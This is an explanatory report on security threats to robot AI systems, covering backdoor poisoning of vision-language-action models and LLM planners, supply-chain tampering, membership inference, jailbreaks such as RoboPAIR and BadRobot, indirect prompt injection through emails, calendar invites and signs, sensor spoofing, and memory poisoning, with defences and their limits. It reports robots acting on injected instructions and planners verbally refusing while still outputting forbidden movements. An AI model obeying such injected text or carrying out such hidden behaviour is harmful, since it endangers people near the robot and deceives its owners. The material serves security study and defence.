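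Research on language models suggests that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor stays nearly constant as models and their training data grow. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones more text. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. It worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data. The number of poisoned examples also mainly determined whether the attack worked in fine-tuning, even when the researchers varied the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

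However, the number of poisoned examples needed depends on the behaviour being implanted. None of the 161 training runs in *SilentCall* produced a working backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those examples made up 49% of the data. Backdoors became common from about 1,000 examples. Anthropic, which took part in the study by Souly and colleagues, says the study found a near-constant number for simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours.

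The share of training data an attacker corrupts matters if the goal is to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a growing share p of the training text and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. The relative increase in perplexity was approximately C · pᵃ, where C and a depend on the model and the length of training. To do this kind of damage, an attacker has to corrupt more text as the collection grows, whereas a backdoor needs only enough examples to teach one association.

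Experiments on robots have not yet shown whether poisoning depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the dataset. Kalra and colleagues varied the poisoned share of a single dataset, so the number of poisoned examples rose with it. *State Backdoor* (2026) reports a share of 10%, with 100 recordings per task. An experiment could settle the question by keeping the number of poisoned episodes fixed and adding ten or a hundred times as many clean ones.

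Differences between robot data and text also make the figure of three episodes less surprising. If the cameras record 30 frames per second, a 15-second episode contains 450 frames, each with its own action, and three episodes contain 1,350. Many of these examples are nearly identical, but together they outnumber the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed. Developers also tend to train on a small robot dataset many times, whereas Souly and colleagues used each fine-tuning example once.

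The projection is also weak because the experiment introduced the poisoned episodes in the last stage of training. In a public collection they would enter earlier, and the owner of an arm would then fine-tune the model on other demonstrations. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, but *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes backdoors in language models that survived three later stages of clean training. The new task descriptions in SmolVLA's data might also have removed a trigger word, though they would not have affected a trigger in the images.

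### Private information in recordings

When a volunteer records a demonstration at home, the camera above the tabletop arm may also capture a letter, a medicine bottle or a child walking past, and the recording times suggest when somebody is home. Volunteers who agree to publish recordings of their homes cannot consent on behalf of their visitors. If a volunteer later deletes a dataset, other people's copies and the models they have trained on it remain.

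Trained models can leak information about their training data even when the recordings stay secret. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a recording tests whether the developer used it in training. Models usually fit their training data better than new data, so an unusually small error on the recording suggests that it was included. The attack does not reconstruct any video, but it can still be harmful. For instance, if all the recordings came from patients at one clinic, finding that someone's recording was included reveals that they were a patient there.

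Wang and colleagues report that membership inference attacks barely beat random guessing on large language models in most settings. VLAs are probably more exposed. *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives several reasons: the fine-tuning datasets are small, developers train on them repeatedly, the range of possible actions is narrow, and successive actions in a trajectory are related. Gong and colleagues cite Peng and colleagues, who could infer membership from either single actions or whole trajectories. Gong and colleagues also cite a surgical VLA in which the numbers representing each surgeon encoded personal style and skill, so someone with access to them could recognise an individual.

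One countermeasure is federated learning, in which each robot trains on its own recordings and sends the developer only the resulting model changes. This keeps the video at home, but the developer can no longer inspect it for poisoned episodes. Another is differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that including or removing any one recording changes the probability of any result by at most a fixed factor. This limits both what the model can reveal about one recording and how much one poisoned recording can affect the model. The limit on poisoning weakens as the attacker adds recordings, and the noise usually makes the model less accurate.

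### Provenance records, signatures and audits

Provenance is a verifiable record of where data came from. For a demonstration, it would list the person, the robot, the place, the time and every later edit. *AIRoA MoMa* records the robot and the site of each session and turns each upload into a separate dataset with its own version tag. If a batch is found to be poisoned, the developer can find the models trained on it and retrain them without it. Provenance is less useful for detecting poisoned data than for cleaning up afterward, because the record of a malicious demonstration can be accurate.

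A digital signature lets others detect changes made to data after it was signed. The contributor's software computes a short fingerprint of the files, which changes if anyone alters a single bit, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the files have not changed since signing. Checking the signature does not detect data that the contributor poisoned before signing, or a signature made with a stolen key. The signature also stops matching when a developer legitimately changes the files, as SmolVLA's developers did when they replaced the task descriptions. The developer then has to sign the new version and keep a link to the old one.

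Platforms can also verify contributors' identities or cap how much of a collection one person supplies. How well a cap works depends on whether an attack requires a percentage of the collection or a fixed number of demonstrations. Contributors to the volunteer data for MolmoAct2 supplied about 100 demonstrations each on average. An attacker who needed 1% of that collection would have to supply about 380, and a cap could prevent that unless the attacker opened several accounts. No workable cap would stop an attacker who needed only three demonstrations. Identity checks also fail when an attacker takes over an honest person's account.

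An audit of the recordings may also miss the poisoned episodes, depending on how many there are. If an auditor watches a random 1% of SmolVLA's 22,900 episodes and recognises every poisoned one, the chance of finding at least one is about 90% if 230 are poisoned (1 − 0.99²³⁰), but about 3% if only three are. With three, the auditor would have to watch over 12,000 episodes, more than half of the collection, to have a 90% chance.

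Software can check every episode, but only for the irregularities its developers thought of. Li and colleagues describe SilentDrift, an attack whose false movements are smooth enough to pass physics-based detectors. Filters that check only movement would also miss the altered images in the driving game. Human auditors can also struggle to spot a trigger that is an everyday object, as in GoBA, another attack in the same survey. If the trigger were a mug on a table, an auditor who watched the whole video would see nothing unusual.

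## Training and model files: hidden behaviour and borrowed components

A robot maker rarely trains a vision-language-action (VLA) model from scratch, so one model can have many suppliers. Li and colleagues describe how OpenVLA's developers started with Prismatic-7B, which joins a LLaMA-2 language model to the SigLIP visual encoder, and trained it on 970,000 robot episodes. A robot maker might then fine-tune OpenVLA for its own arm, add a small component from another developer and send the result to customers in a software update. Anyone who handles the model along the way can alter it.

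| Handover | Who could alter the model | What the recipient can check |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained vision and language parts go to the VLA's developer | The parts' developers, or people who edit the web pages they train on | The publisher's signature and the parts' performance on ordinary tasks |
| The VLA's developer publishes the model | The developer's staff, contributors of demonstrations, or a hired training service | Training records, if the developer releases them |
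| The robot maker downloads the file | Anyone who controls the publisher's account or the download site | The file's fingerprint and signature |
| A specialist supplies a fine-tuned version or an add-on | The specialist, or whoever supplied the training data | The add-on's own signature and its success rate on the buyer's tasks |
| The robot receives an update | Anyone who can make the robot accept a false update | The signature on the update |

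These checks can confirm where a file came from or how well the model does on chosen tasks, but they cannot rule out a hidden behaviour. A model file contains millions or billions of numbers, and nobody can tell what each one does by reading them, as an engineer can with lines of source code. Repeating the training to check the file would require the original data and a great deal of computing power, and would usually produce different numbers anyway because of small differences between runs.

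Liu and colleagues class a backdoor as a supply-chain attack, even if its trigger is an object that appears only when the robot is in use, because the attacker compromised the model first. Removing the object stops the misbehaviour temporarily, but the model remains compromised.

### How a model hides a second behaviour

Poisoned demonstrations can teach a model one behaviour for ordinary scenes and another for scenes with a trigger. An attacker who also controls the training can separate the two more sharply. *BadVLA* (2025) describes such an attack on OpenVLA, tested in LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. The first stage of training kept the model's internal representation of ordinary images close to that of an untouched copy, and pushed the representation of images with the trigger far away. The similarity between the representations of images with and without the trigger fell from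 0.98 to 0.21, on a scale where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The second stage trained the rest of the model only on clean data, so it learned to act well on ordinary representations but not on those of images with the trigger.

When the trigger was a red mug, the model succeeded in 95% to 100% of attempts without the mug and in 0% to 5% with it. The arm began each triggered attempt normally and then drifted off course, which could look like an ordinary failure. The attacker could make the robot fail but could not choose what it did instead.

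It is harder for an attacker to choose the robot's action, especially outside a simulator. *AttackVLA* (2025) tested a backdoor meant to make a real Franka arm carry out a different task, such as throwing food away. The arm completed the attacker's task in 50% of triggered attempts, and its normal success rate was 60%. Both backdoors tested on the real arm did worse than in simulation.

### From words to objects and joint positions

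A trigger word has to reach the model in an instruction, whereas a trigger object only has to be in view. To use a word, the attacker needs a way to give the robot commands or has to wait for someone else to use it, and software that rephrases instructions may remove it. Words also seem to be less dependable triggers for VLAs. *TabVLA* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found that backdoors with visual triggers carried over to other sets of test tasks, while those with text triggers alone largely failed.

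Early visual triggers were flat patterns added to the camera image. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inject Once Survive Later* that such patterns are conspicuous and work poorly when a robot has several cameras. A solid object used as a trigger looks natural from every side. But an everyday object can also set off the backdoor when no attacker is present, which the attacker may not intend.

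Some newer attacks need no visible trigger. *State Backdoor* uses the position of a robot arm's joints at the start of a task, and its search method favours positions close to normal ones. *StepTrigger* (2026) uses the contact state of a legged robot, such as which feet are on the ground. A filter that examines only words and camera images would miss both triggers.

Some attacks still use words as triggers, however. *TrapVLA* (2026) used different phrases to make a real six-jointed arm fail in different ways, without altering the camera images. Words also remain the obvious choice for attacking a planner that accepts only text.

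### Trigger words in a language-model planner

Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025), in *MuTRAP*, hid a backdoor in a robot planner without changing its language model. Their work, from Binghamton University, appeared at IROS 2026, a large robotics conference. It concerns a common arrangement in which many robots share one language model on a central server, and each robot adapts the model to its own job with a soft prompt. A soft prompt is a short list of learned numbers that the software places before the user's request. The planner's output is

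y = F(P ⊕ x)

where F is the language model, P is the soft prompt, x is the request and ⊕ means joining the two. Training changes only P. In these experiments P had the length of 64 tokens. For Llama-2-7B, at 4,096 numbers per token, that makes about 262,000 numbers, or 0.004% of the size of the model.

Al Nahian and colleagues trained soft prompts for seven language models on 5,000 household tasks with matching plans. They used two trigger words and poisoned a tenth of the data for each. They assume an attacker who either supplies the soft prompt's training data or runs the training, and who can later get a trigger word into a request. This attacker cannot tamper with the central model or the robot's hardware.

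With a trigger in the request, the planners produced between 97.3% and 100% of the harmful steps, depending on the model and the trigger. The score gives partial credit, so a plan with two of three harmful steps counts as two-thirds. Without a trigger, at least 99.4% of the output was free of harmful steps. This second score does not measure the quality of the plan, so a useless but harmless plan also scores 100%.

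The researchers therefore ran ordinary plans for six tasks in VirtualHome, a household simulator. Average success was slightly higher after the attack for all five models they tested this way. With Llama-2-7B, for example, it rose from 68.8% to 70.7%. Success on individual tasks sometimes changed much more. The same model's success at working on a computer fell from 96.9% to 61.5%, while its success at watching television rose from 4.7% to 50.8%. An owner who knew how a clean planner performed on each task might have noticed these changes, although ordinary variation between training runs could also produce differences this large.

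Several triggers are more useful to an attacker than one, because the attacker can switch words if somebody becomes suspicious, but they are also harder to plant. When the researchers gave GPT2-Large ten triggers chosen by hand or at random, unrelated words set off the harmful plan up to 71.6% of the time, so an owner who tried a few odd words would soon have found the backdoor. With triggers chosen by an optimisation method, the figure was 2.5%, and the least reliable trigger still worked 97.5% of the time.

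The team also ran a backdoored planner on a real UR5e arm, which picked up a toy knife and used it on a toy hand. The test showed that a robot can carry out such a plan, but the team did not measure how often it would succeed.

### Checking the plan before the robot acts

A planner writes its steps in words, so a second model can check them before the robot moves. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping team, presents a defence based on this idea. The defence first removes from the room's description any objects that the plan does not involve. A language model acting as judge then examines one step at a time, together with the earlier steps and the current state of the room. If the judge labels the step harmless, another language model call predicts how the step would change the room, and the judge moves on to the next step. The robot stops at the first step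 that the judge labels malicious.

The step-by-step method is meant for harm that is not apparent from any single action. Pouring bleach into a cup, moving the cup and serving coffee in it may each look harmless, especially when other steps come between them.

To test the defence, the researchers took 750 ordinary VirtualHome plans and inserted harmful behaviours from a set of 91 that they wrote by hand. The harmful steps were consecutive in the easy cases and separated by at least five harmless steps in the hardest. They compared the defence with a simple method in which the judge reads the whole plan and the full description of the room at once. In the table, precision is the share of flagged plans that were malicious, and recall is the share of malicious plans that the judge flagged.

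| Judge | Simple method: precision | Simple method: recall | PROTEA: precision | PROTEA: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 94.0% | 80.7% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 85.5% | 75.4% | 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 95.5% | 68.9% | 94.6% |

PROTEA performed worse than the simple method with these three judges. It caught about the same share of malicious plans, but the figures imply roughly two, eight and a half, and six times as many false alarms, respectively. The judges treated single steps, such as walking towards a bin, as suspicious. PROTEA helped three weaker judges, which had caught only 51% to 79% of malicious plans with the simple method. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may need PROTEA even less.

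The step-by-step method is also slower. A ten-step plan can take 20 calls to a language model where the simple method takes one. False alarms would be a greater nuisance in a real home than in the test, because almost every plan in a real home is harmless.

Altaweel and colleagues did not run PROTEA on plans from the MuTRAP planners. The harmful steps in the MuTRAP examples are next to each other, as in the easy cases. However, the test set covers harm to people mainly through hazards such as poisoning and fire, and has no category for direct injuries such as a cut hand. PROTEA also needs a plan to check, so it would not help with the tabletop arm, whose VLA outputs only joint positions.

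### Backdoors on two industrial arms

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor on two commercial arms, a FANUC LR Mate 200iD and an xArm 6, in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*. The model was a visuomotor policy, which turns camera images into movements. It is much smaller than a typical VLA and takes no written instructions. The attacker could change only the training data. The researchers altered five demonstrations for each model, or 10% of the data, so that the arm would drop an item while lifting it whenever a common workshop object lay at the edge of the scene.

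The arm sorted screws by colour in one task and placed parts and supplies on a tray in the other. Each figure below comes from ten runs.

| Arm and task | Task completed, no trigger | Attack carried out, trigger present |
|---|---|---|
| FANUC, sorting | 8 | 9 |
| FANUC, placing | 10 | 9 |
| xArm, sorting | 10 | 10 |
| xArm, placing | 9 | 8 |

Overall, the attack worked in 36 of 40 triggered runs. The movement stayed within the limits on joint position, speed and force, so a safety system that enforces only those limits would have allowed it. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues conclude that the backdoor did not reduce normal performance, but they give no results for a model trained on clean data. The arms completed 37 of 40 ordinary runs, but a clean model might have completed all 40. Ten runs also leave a wide margin of error, since 8 successes out of 10 are consistent with a true rate between about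 44% and 97%.

The same study compared two defences on the sorting task. The first was further training on clean demonstrations, in three different amounts. In five triggered runs for each amount, the arm still carried out the attack four, four and three times, and it never completed its task. The second defence edited the camera images and left the model unchanged. Software used clean demonstrations to work out which parts of the image mattered for the task, then painted over other areas that attracted the model's attention. With this filter, the arm completed the task in all five triggered runs.

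Zhang, Zeng and colleagues also report one attack among those five runs, but do not explain how this fits with five successes. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless the arm dropped a screw and then recovered.

The filter slows the arm somewhat on small computers. In ten minutes on an NVIDIA Jetson, a computer made for robots, the arm completed 29 cycles with the filter and 32 without it, about 9% fewer. On a desktop graphics card it completed 32 with the filter and 31 without, so a difference of a cycle or so may be chance. The filter would miss a trigger on the workpiece or a trigger word. Painting over unexpected objects could also be dangerous if the object is a person's hand, which the experiments did not test.

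### Whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor

Most owners fine-tune a downloaded model on their own demonstrations. This changes the weights and could erase a backdoor, but published results conflict on whether it does. *BadVLA* reports that its backdoor survived when the researchers retrained the model for a different set of LIBERO tasks. Across the twelve combinations they tried, the attack scored between 71% and 100%, averaging 93%. An article by the security company VicOne, *How Robot AI Model Poisoning Turns Firmware Supply Chain Attacks Into Physical Safety Risks*, treats this persistence as confirmed. But Zhou and colleagues tested the same attack after clean fine-tuning and measured an average of 31.7% on OpenVLA.

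Both papers calculate the score in the same way:

score = min(1, (1 − S_T / C_T) · S_N / C_N)

S is the success rate of the backdoored model, and C is the success rate of a clean one. The subscript T means the trigger is present, and N means it is absent. A backdoored model scores 100% if it always fails with the trigger and does as well as a clean model without it.

The difference between 93% and 31.7% may come from the experiments' designs, though neither paper isolates the cause. *BadVLA* started with a model already tuned for one set of tasks and moved it to another. Zhou and colleagues planted the backdoor in a base model before the owner's first fine-tuning, which is closer to what happens when someone downloads a general model.

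Zhou and colleagues then designed a backdoor to survive fine-tuning. They found that fine-tuning changed a VLA's vision and language parts 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that process joint readings and produce actions. A backdoor confined to the stable parts scored 95.3% after clean fine-tuning, compared with 42.2% when it was spread over the whole model and 10.8% when it was placed in the parts that change most. The method also worked on two other VLAs in simulation, averaging 85.9% and 91.7%. The attacker needs full control of the base model before it is published, so a volunteer who contributes a few bad demonstrations could not carry out this attack.

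On a real Franka arm the score was 79.8%, but even a clean model completed only 29.3% of its tasks. The backdoored model completed 28.3% without the trigger and about 5% with it. The score therefore measures the drop in completed tasks and does not mean that the arm did what the attacker wanted 79.8% of the time.

Li and colleagues note that developers typically freeze the visual encoder during robot training, or change it only slightly, to keep what it learned from web images. This also preserves any backdoor an attacker has hidden in the encoder. Fine-tuning weakens some backdoors, but owners can't rely on it to clean a model from an untrusted source.

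### Adapters, file formats and libraries

Fine-tuning all the weights of a large model is expensive, so many developers train an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that modifies a frozen model. In the usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the software replaces a table of weights W with

W′ = W + BA

where B and A are two much thinner tables. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With a common thickness of 16, B and A together contain about 131,000, or 0.8% as many.

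LoRA adapters are small files that are easy to share, and they can carry a backdoor. Li and colleagues describe how an attacker can submit a poisoned dataset to a commercial LoRA training service and get back a compromised model, without access to the full weights. A robot maker that verifies the base model but accepts an adapter from an unknown source may miss a backdoor, even though it has checked more than 99% of the weights.

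Some model files can do harm as soon as they are opened, before the model produces any action. Many Python programs save models in the pickle format, which can contain instructions for rebuilding data. A malicious file can use those instructions to run any program on the computer that opens it. PyTorch, the machine-learning library that LeRobot is built on, has a restricted loading mode intended to prevent this. In April 2025 its maintainers disclosed a flaw, CVE-2025-32434, that let a crafted file run code despite the restriction. Version 2.6 fixes it. A flaw in such a widely used library can affect robot software even if the software's developers made no mistakes.

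The safetensors format, from Hugging Face, stores only numbers and a description of how to arrange them, so opening such a file does not run code from it. The numbers can still encode a backdoor, and a model may come with separate Python code that the recipient has to run.

Attackers may also be able to tamper with a model at the last handover, from the maker to the robot. According to VicOne, outsiders could obtain the encryption keys that protect a robot's firmware packages, a weakness disclosed as CVE-2026-1442. An attacker with those keys could build an altered package, possibly containing a backdoored model, that passes the robot's integrity checks. VicOne reports no case of such an attack.

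### Defences during and after training

Constrained safety training teaches a model to avoid harm while it learns its tasks. SafeVLA, which Li and colleagues cite as an example, adds explicit safety constraints to the optimisation of the policy. The general form of such an objective is:

maximise J_R(θ) subject to J_Cᵢ(θ) ≤ bᵢ for every i

Here θ is the model's weights and J_R is the average reward for completing tasks. J_Cᵢ is the average cost of one kind of unsafe event, such as a collision, and bᵢ is the highest average cost the designers will accept. Training usually attaches a penalty to each cost and raises that penalty while the cost is above its limit. Separate limits prevent the model from making up for extra collisions by working faster, as it could with a single combined score.

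This method is designed to prevent accidents and offers little protection against a backdoor. Suppose the limit is one collision per 100 episodes, and a trigger that always causes a collision appears in one training episode out of 10,000. The trigger then adds an average of 0.0001 collisions per episode, a hundredth of the limit, so the model can satisfy the constraint and keep the backdoor. Constrained training is also expensive on real robots, because the model learns by trying actions and sometimes failing.

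Some backdoor detectors search a language model for one unusually strong link between certain words and a fixed output, and others try to reconstruct the trigger. Al Nahian and colleagues argue that a backdoor with many triggers weakens both approaches, but they leave formal tests of defences to later work. LoRAScan, a detector cited in *StepTrigger*, checks adapters for sudden spikes in internal activity.

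Zhou and colleagues tested three simple countermeasures against their persistent backdoor in VLAs. Without any defence, the attack scored 95.3% and the model completed 95.0% of its ordinary tasks. Heavy compression of the camera images lowered these figures to 87.5% and 90.8%. Adding noise to the images lowered both to 91.5%, and resetting a fifth of the model's modules gave 90.4% and 93.2%. Each countermeasure reduced normal performance by about two to four percentage points and left the backdoor working. The attack's designers ran these tests themselves, and a specialised defence might do better. They suggest looking for parts of a model that change suspiciously little during fine-tuning.

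Signatures protect model weights during handovers in the same way that they protect datasets. A computer that processes one gigabyte per second needs only 14 seconds to check the signature on a model with seven billion parameters at two bytes each. A signature would expose a file that someone swapped on a download site, but not the backdoor that Zhou and colleagues planted, because their attacker controls the model before publication and could sign it like any other. A robot needs only the public key to check an update, so the maker has no reason to store the secret signing key on the robot, where a thief might find it.

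A component inventory, often called a bill of materials, lists a product's base model, adapters, datasets and software libraries, with the version and fingerprint of each. It doesn't prevent attacks by itself, but it shortens the response to one. When PyTorch's maintainers disclosed their flaw, a robot maker with an inventory could look up which products contained an affected version. Someone has to update the inventory with every release and include even small components. In the MuTRAP experiments, the attacker changed only the soft prompt, so an inventory that left it out would have missed the compromised component.

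## Deployment: instructions, scenes and sensors that mislead the model

A robot can do the wrong thing even if its owner has checked the training data and verified the model file, because the model computes every action from the inputs it receives at that moment. These inputs are the user's request, any other text the system reads, sensor signals and whatever the system has stored from earlier tasks. An attacker needs a different kind of access to tamper with each input, and a filter for harmful requests does not protect against a distorted image.

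### The user's own instruction

Developers train most language models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a way of wording a request so that the model complies anyway. The attacker corrupts the task first, so the planner pursues a bad goal, and the robot's movements can all be technically correct. If the person giving the instruction is not the rightful user, the attack is also a direct prompt injection. Either way, the attacker only needs access to the robot's text box or microphone.

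Two studies from 2024 showed that jailbreaks work on robots. In one, *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) tried to make each of three robot systems perform seven harmful actions, with five attempts per action. Their method, RoboPAIR, has one language model repeatedly rewrite a request while others score the results. It extends PAIR, an attack on chatbots, mainly by adding a check that the robot has the functions the plan calls for.

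| System | Attacker's access | Plain request | PAIR | RoboPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Dolphins, a driving model | Everything, including the weights | 5 of 35 | 9 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled robot with a GPT-4o planner | The planner and its standing instructions, but not the controllers | 1 of 35 | 5 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Unitree Go2, a robot dog with GPT-3.5 | Voice commands | 3 of 35 | 17 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

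The rows measure slightly different things. Dolphins only wrote driving plans, whereas an attempt on the Go2 counted only if the robot dog physically did what the attacker wanted. The researchers had also obtained the Go2's hidden standing instructions and prepared the wording of their attacks offline, advantages a passer-by would lack.

The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) objects that methods such as RoboPAIR take a lot of computing and need significant access to the target. That is a fair objection to the automated search, but attacking the Go2 did not require one. Two simpler kinds of rewording, which the researchers wrote by hand, succeeded 31 and 34 times out of 35.

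Robey and colleagues suggest that robots are harder to align than chatbots because whether an action is harmful depends on the surroundings. Walking forward one metre, for example, is harmless unless somebody is standing in the way. The model controlling the Go2 robot dog could also switch off its obstacle avoidance, because the manufacturer had let the model call that function.

*BadRobot* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found that a model's words can contradict its actions. A planner often returns a sentence for the user and a list of movements for the robot in the same output. Some models apologised and declined in the sentence but still put the forbidden movement in the list. The robot's software executes the list, so the refusal had no effect.

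With GPT-4-turbo as the planner, plain harmful requests produced the harmful action 25% of the time, while the three BadRobot methods produced it 65% to 83% of the time. Ordinary chatbot jailbreaks succeeded only 1% to 14% of the time, less often than plain requests, because they conflicted with the model's assigned role as a robot. On two real robot arms, the BadRobot methods succeeded 68.57% of the time on average, compared with 22.85% for plain requests.

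Liu and colleagues point out that an attack succeeds only if the model agrees to the instruction, the planner produces a plan that fits the attacker's goal, and the robot can carry it out. *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation* (2026) reports a real-robot test in which 18 of 20 harmful instructions (90%) got past the security checks, but the robot completed only 12 (60%). Counting compliance alone would have overstated the attack's physical success rate.

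Newer models have not solved the problem. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites a test in which RoboPAIR succeeded 81.11% of the time against Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 Preview, the predecessor of the planner described earlier. In November 2026, Sun and Zhang's *When Coding Agents Get Arms* tested three OpenAI models as coding agents that wrote and ran their own programs to control a simulated arm. None of the models refused any openly harmful request. These requests included drawing hateful symbols, so they are hard to compare with the 2024 requests involving collisions and bombs.

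When the agents in that test did no harm, it was because they had failed at the task. GPT-6 Astra carried out 50% of the harmful requests at its lowest reasoning setting and 100% at its highest. The agents' lack of skill had limited the harm they did, and that protection disappears as models improve.

### Text from a page, an email or a sign

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker leaves text where the system will read it during a legitimate task for its user, instead of addressing the system directly. As with the note on the table, the system may read the text correctly through its camera but wrongly treat it as an instruction to follow.

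An early attack with physical effects targeted a software agent. Researchers at the Black Hat security conference in 2025 placed text in a calendar invitation that led Google's Gemini assistant to operate smart-home devices after its user asked for a summary of the calendar. The effects included opening windows and turning off lights, according to Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home*. The attacker needed only the ability to send an invitation. Engadget describes such attacks as "exceedingly rare" but difficult to defend against.

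Sun and Zhang tested the same weakness in agents that control a robotic arm. They hid instructions in emails, vendor updates and the messages that the arm's driver software returns. The attacks succeeded on nine or ten of 11 tasks (82% to 91%), depending on the model and its settings, so the models differed by at most one task.

In one of these tasks, an email led the agent to reduce a joint's permitted rotation from 320 degrees to 40, which left the arm unable to reach much of its workspace. In another, the robot pressed a key on a nearby computer, which approved the installation of malicious software. An agent normally has to ask the user before installing software directly, but that rule did not cover the robot's key presses. All the injection results come from simulation. The real-arm trials covered five other tasks, once each.

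Robots can also pick up instructions from their surroundings. UC Santa Cruz's *misleading text can hijack ai enabled robots* (2026) describes CHAI, a study in which text on signs and other objects altered the decisions of autonomous systems. According to the study's abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *Prompt Injection Via Road Signs* (2026), CHAI searches systematically for effective wording. This takes more preparation than writing a note by hand, but one person can prepare the text and another can put up the sign.

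At Black Hat in August 2026, the team BT6 made a Unitree Go2 robot dog behave aggressively using only input to its camera and microphone. The Russian trade journalist Antipov (2026) reports in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* that the team did not break into the controller, steal credentials or change the firmware. The models were Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and 2.0. The demonstration shows that the attack is possible, but Antipov does not give the number of attempts, so its reliability is unknown.

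A microphone makes direct and indirect injection harder to distinguish, because it picks up both the owner's commands and everyone else's conversation. Unless the software can tell speakers apart, anyone within earshot can give commands as if they were a user. The consequences can extend beyond one bad movement. A talk listed in CCC's *Skynet Starter Kit* described how a single spoken or typed sentence to the AI agent on a Unitree humanoid opened the way to full control of the robot.

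### Distorted camera, sound and range signals

A sensor attack corrupts the measurement before the model interprets it. The pattern stuck on a mug is one example. Interference with a microphone can make speech-recognition software output words that nobody said. A laser range sensor (LiDAR) measures distance as d = ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the time a pulse takes to return. A false pulse that arrives 10 nanoseconds before the real one therefore makes a wall appear 1.5 metres closer than it is.

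The error then passes through components that are working properly. If the arm's software estimates that the brick is 5 cm to the right of its true position, the planner chooses a sensible route to the wrong place and the controller follows it exactly. Liu and colleagues describe a related attack that forges the structured information computed from the sensors, such as an object's position or a report that a grasp succeeded. Neither attack requires changing the user's goal or inserting a suspicious sentence, so a filter for malicious text doesn't detect either one.

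*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes spoofing, which supplies a false signal, from jamming, which drowns out the real one. It links both to navigation failures and reduced awareness of the surroundings. Jamming is usually easier to notice because a sensor that returns nothing looks broken, while a spoofed sensor returns plausible numbers.

These attacks often require more knowledge than a misleading sign does. Li, Zheng and colleagues list 29 attacks on camera-based perception, 20 of which assume white-box access. Fifteen of the 29 are digital attacks, which change the image data and therefore require a way into the robot's data stream. The other 14 are physical attacks, which change something in front of the camera, so somebody has to get an object or a light source into the right place.

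Anyone can study the published SmolVLA, but a pattern designed for it may work less well on the version the tabletop arm's owner fine-tuned.

### From a single image to a moving robot

Much of the older research on distorted images tested classifiers, which assign a label to one picture. The attacker succeeds if the label is wrong, but the error doesn't affect the next picture. On a robot, the error can grow because each movement changes the next view.

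The same movement can also defeat the attack. According to Liu and colleagues, a physical attack has to survive variation in viewing angle, distance and lighting, partial obstruction, the robot's own motion and automatic camera exposure. When a camera on the gripper moves from 60 cm to 20 cm away from a printed pattern, the pattern becomes about three times as wide in the image. Liu and colleagues also say that real-world tests remain weaker than digital ones, even though half of the 58 attacks they surveyed involve sensors.

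How much changes in viewpoint protect a robot from a misleading pattern depends on the attacker's goal. Suppose a pattern misleads the model from 80% of viewpoints, and the model computes ten action chunks during a task, each from a different viewpoint. Assume also that the pattern's success at one viewpoint doesn't affect its chance of success at another. An attacker who has to steer the arm throughout needs the pattern to work for all ten chunks, which happens about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). An attacker who only wants to knock a cup over may need it to work for just one chunk, which is almost certain. Real viewpoints are not independent, because neighbouring ones resemble each other, but steering a robot will generally still be harder than spoiling its task.

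Action chunks also affect the timing of an attack. An arm that runs 25 actions per chunk at 50 Hz uses a new image every half second. A camera that records 30 frames per second produces 15 frames in that time, and the model receives one of them. A brief flash of light will probably miss that frame, but if it hits, it influences the next half second of movement.

### Stored memory and retrieved documents

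Some robots and software agents keep notes between tasks, such as where the owner wants bricks placed. They may also search a collection of documents and add relevant passages to the model's context. Memory poisoning means inserting false or malicious content into these notes or documents. The inserted content may have no effect until a later task retrieves it.

The attacker needs to write to the memory only once, for example through a conversation with the robot, a document it files away or a tool result it saves. Liu and colleagues compare the result to a persistent break-in. An ordinary injection usually ends when the text leaves the model's context, but software can retrieve a poisoned note repeatedly as if it were experience.

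Automatic summaries make this worse. Suppose the arm's planner reads a label with the words "empty this tray first" and records the words and their source. If the software later condenses its notes, the entry may become "empty the tray before sorting", which no longer shows that the instruction came from a label. Deleting the original note would not remove the instruction, because the summary is a separate record.

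A changed settings file has a similar effect. Sun and Zhang write the next state of the world as

s_{t+1} = T_θ(s_t, a_t)

where s is the state, a is the action and θ is the robot's configuration. A misleading instruction usually corrupts particular actions. Changing θ, as the email about the joint limit did, alters how the robot carries out every later action, including those that its rightful user requests.

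Researchers have done little work on the security of memory so far. Only two of the 58 attacks and two of the 61 defences that Liu and colleagues surveyed concern memory or other stored and retrieved context. One of the attacks made a planner write defective programs under conditions the attacker chose, by altering a few of the worked examples in its context without changing the model. Li, Zheng and colleagues also describe a privacy risk, since someone who extracts a robot's memory may obtain its logs and its users' data.

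### Input filters and false alarms

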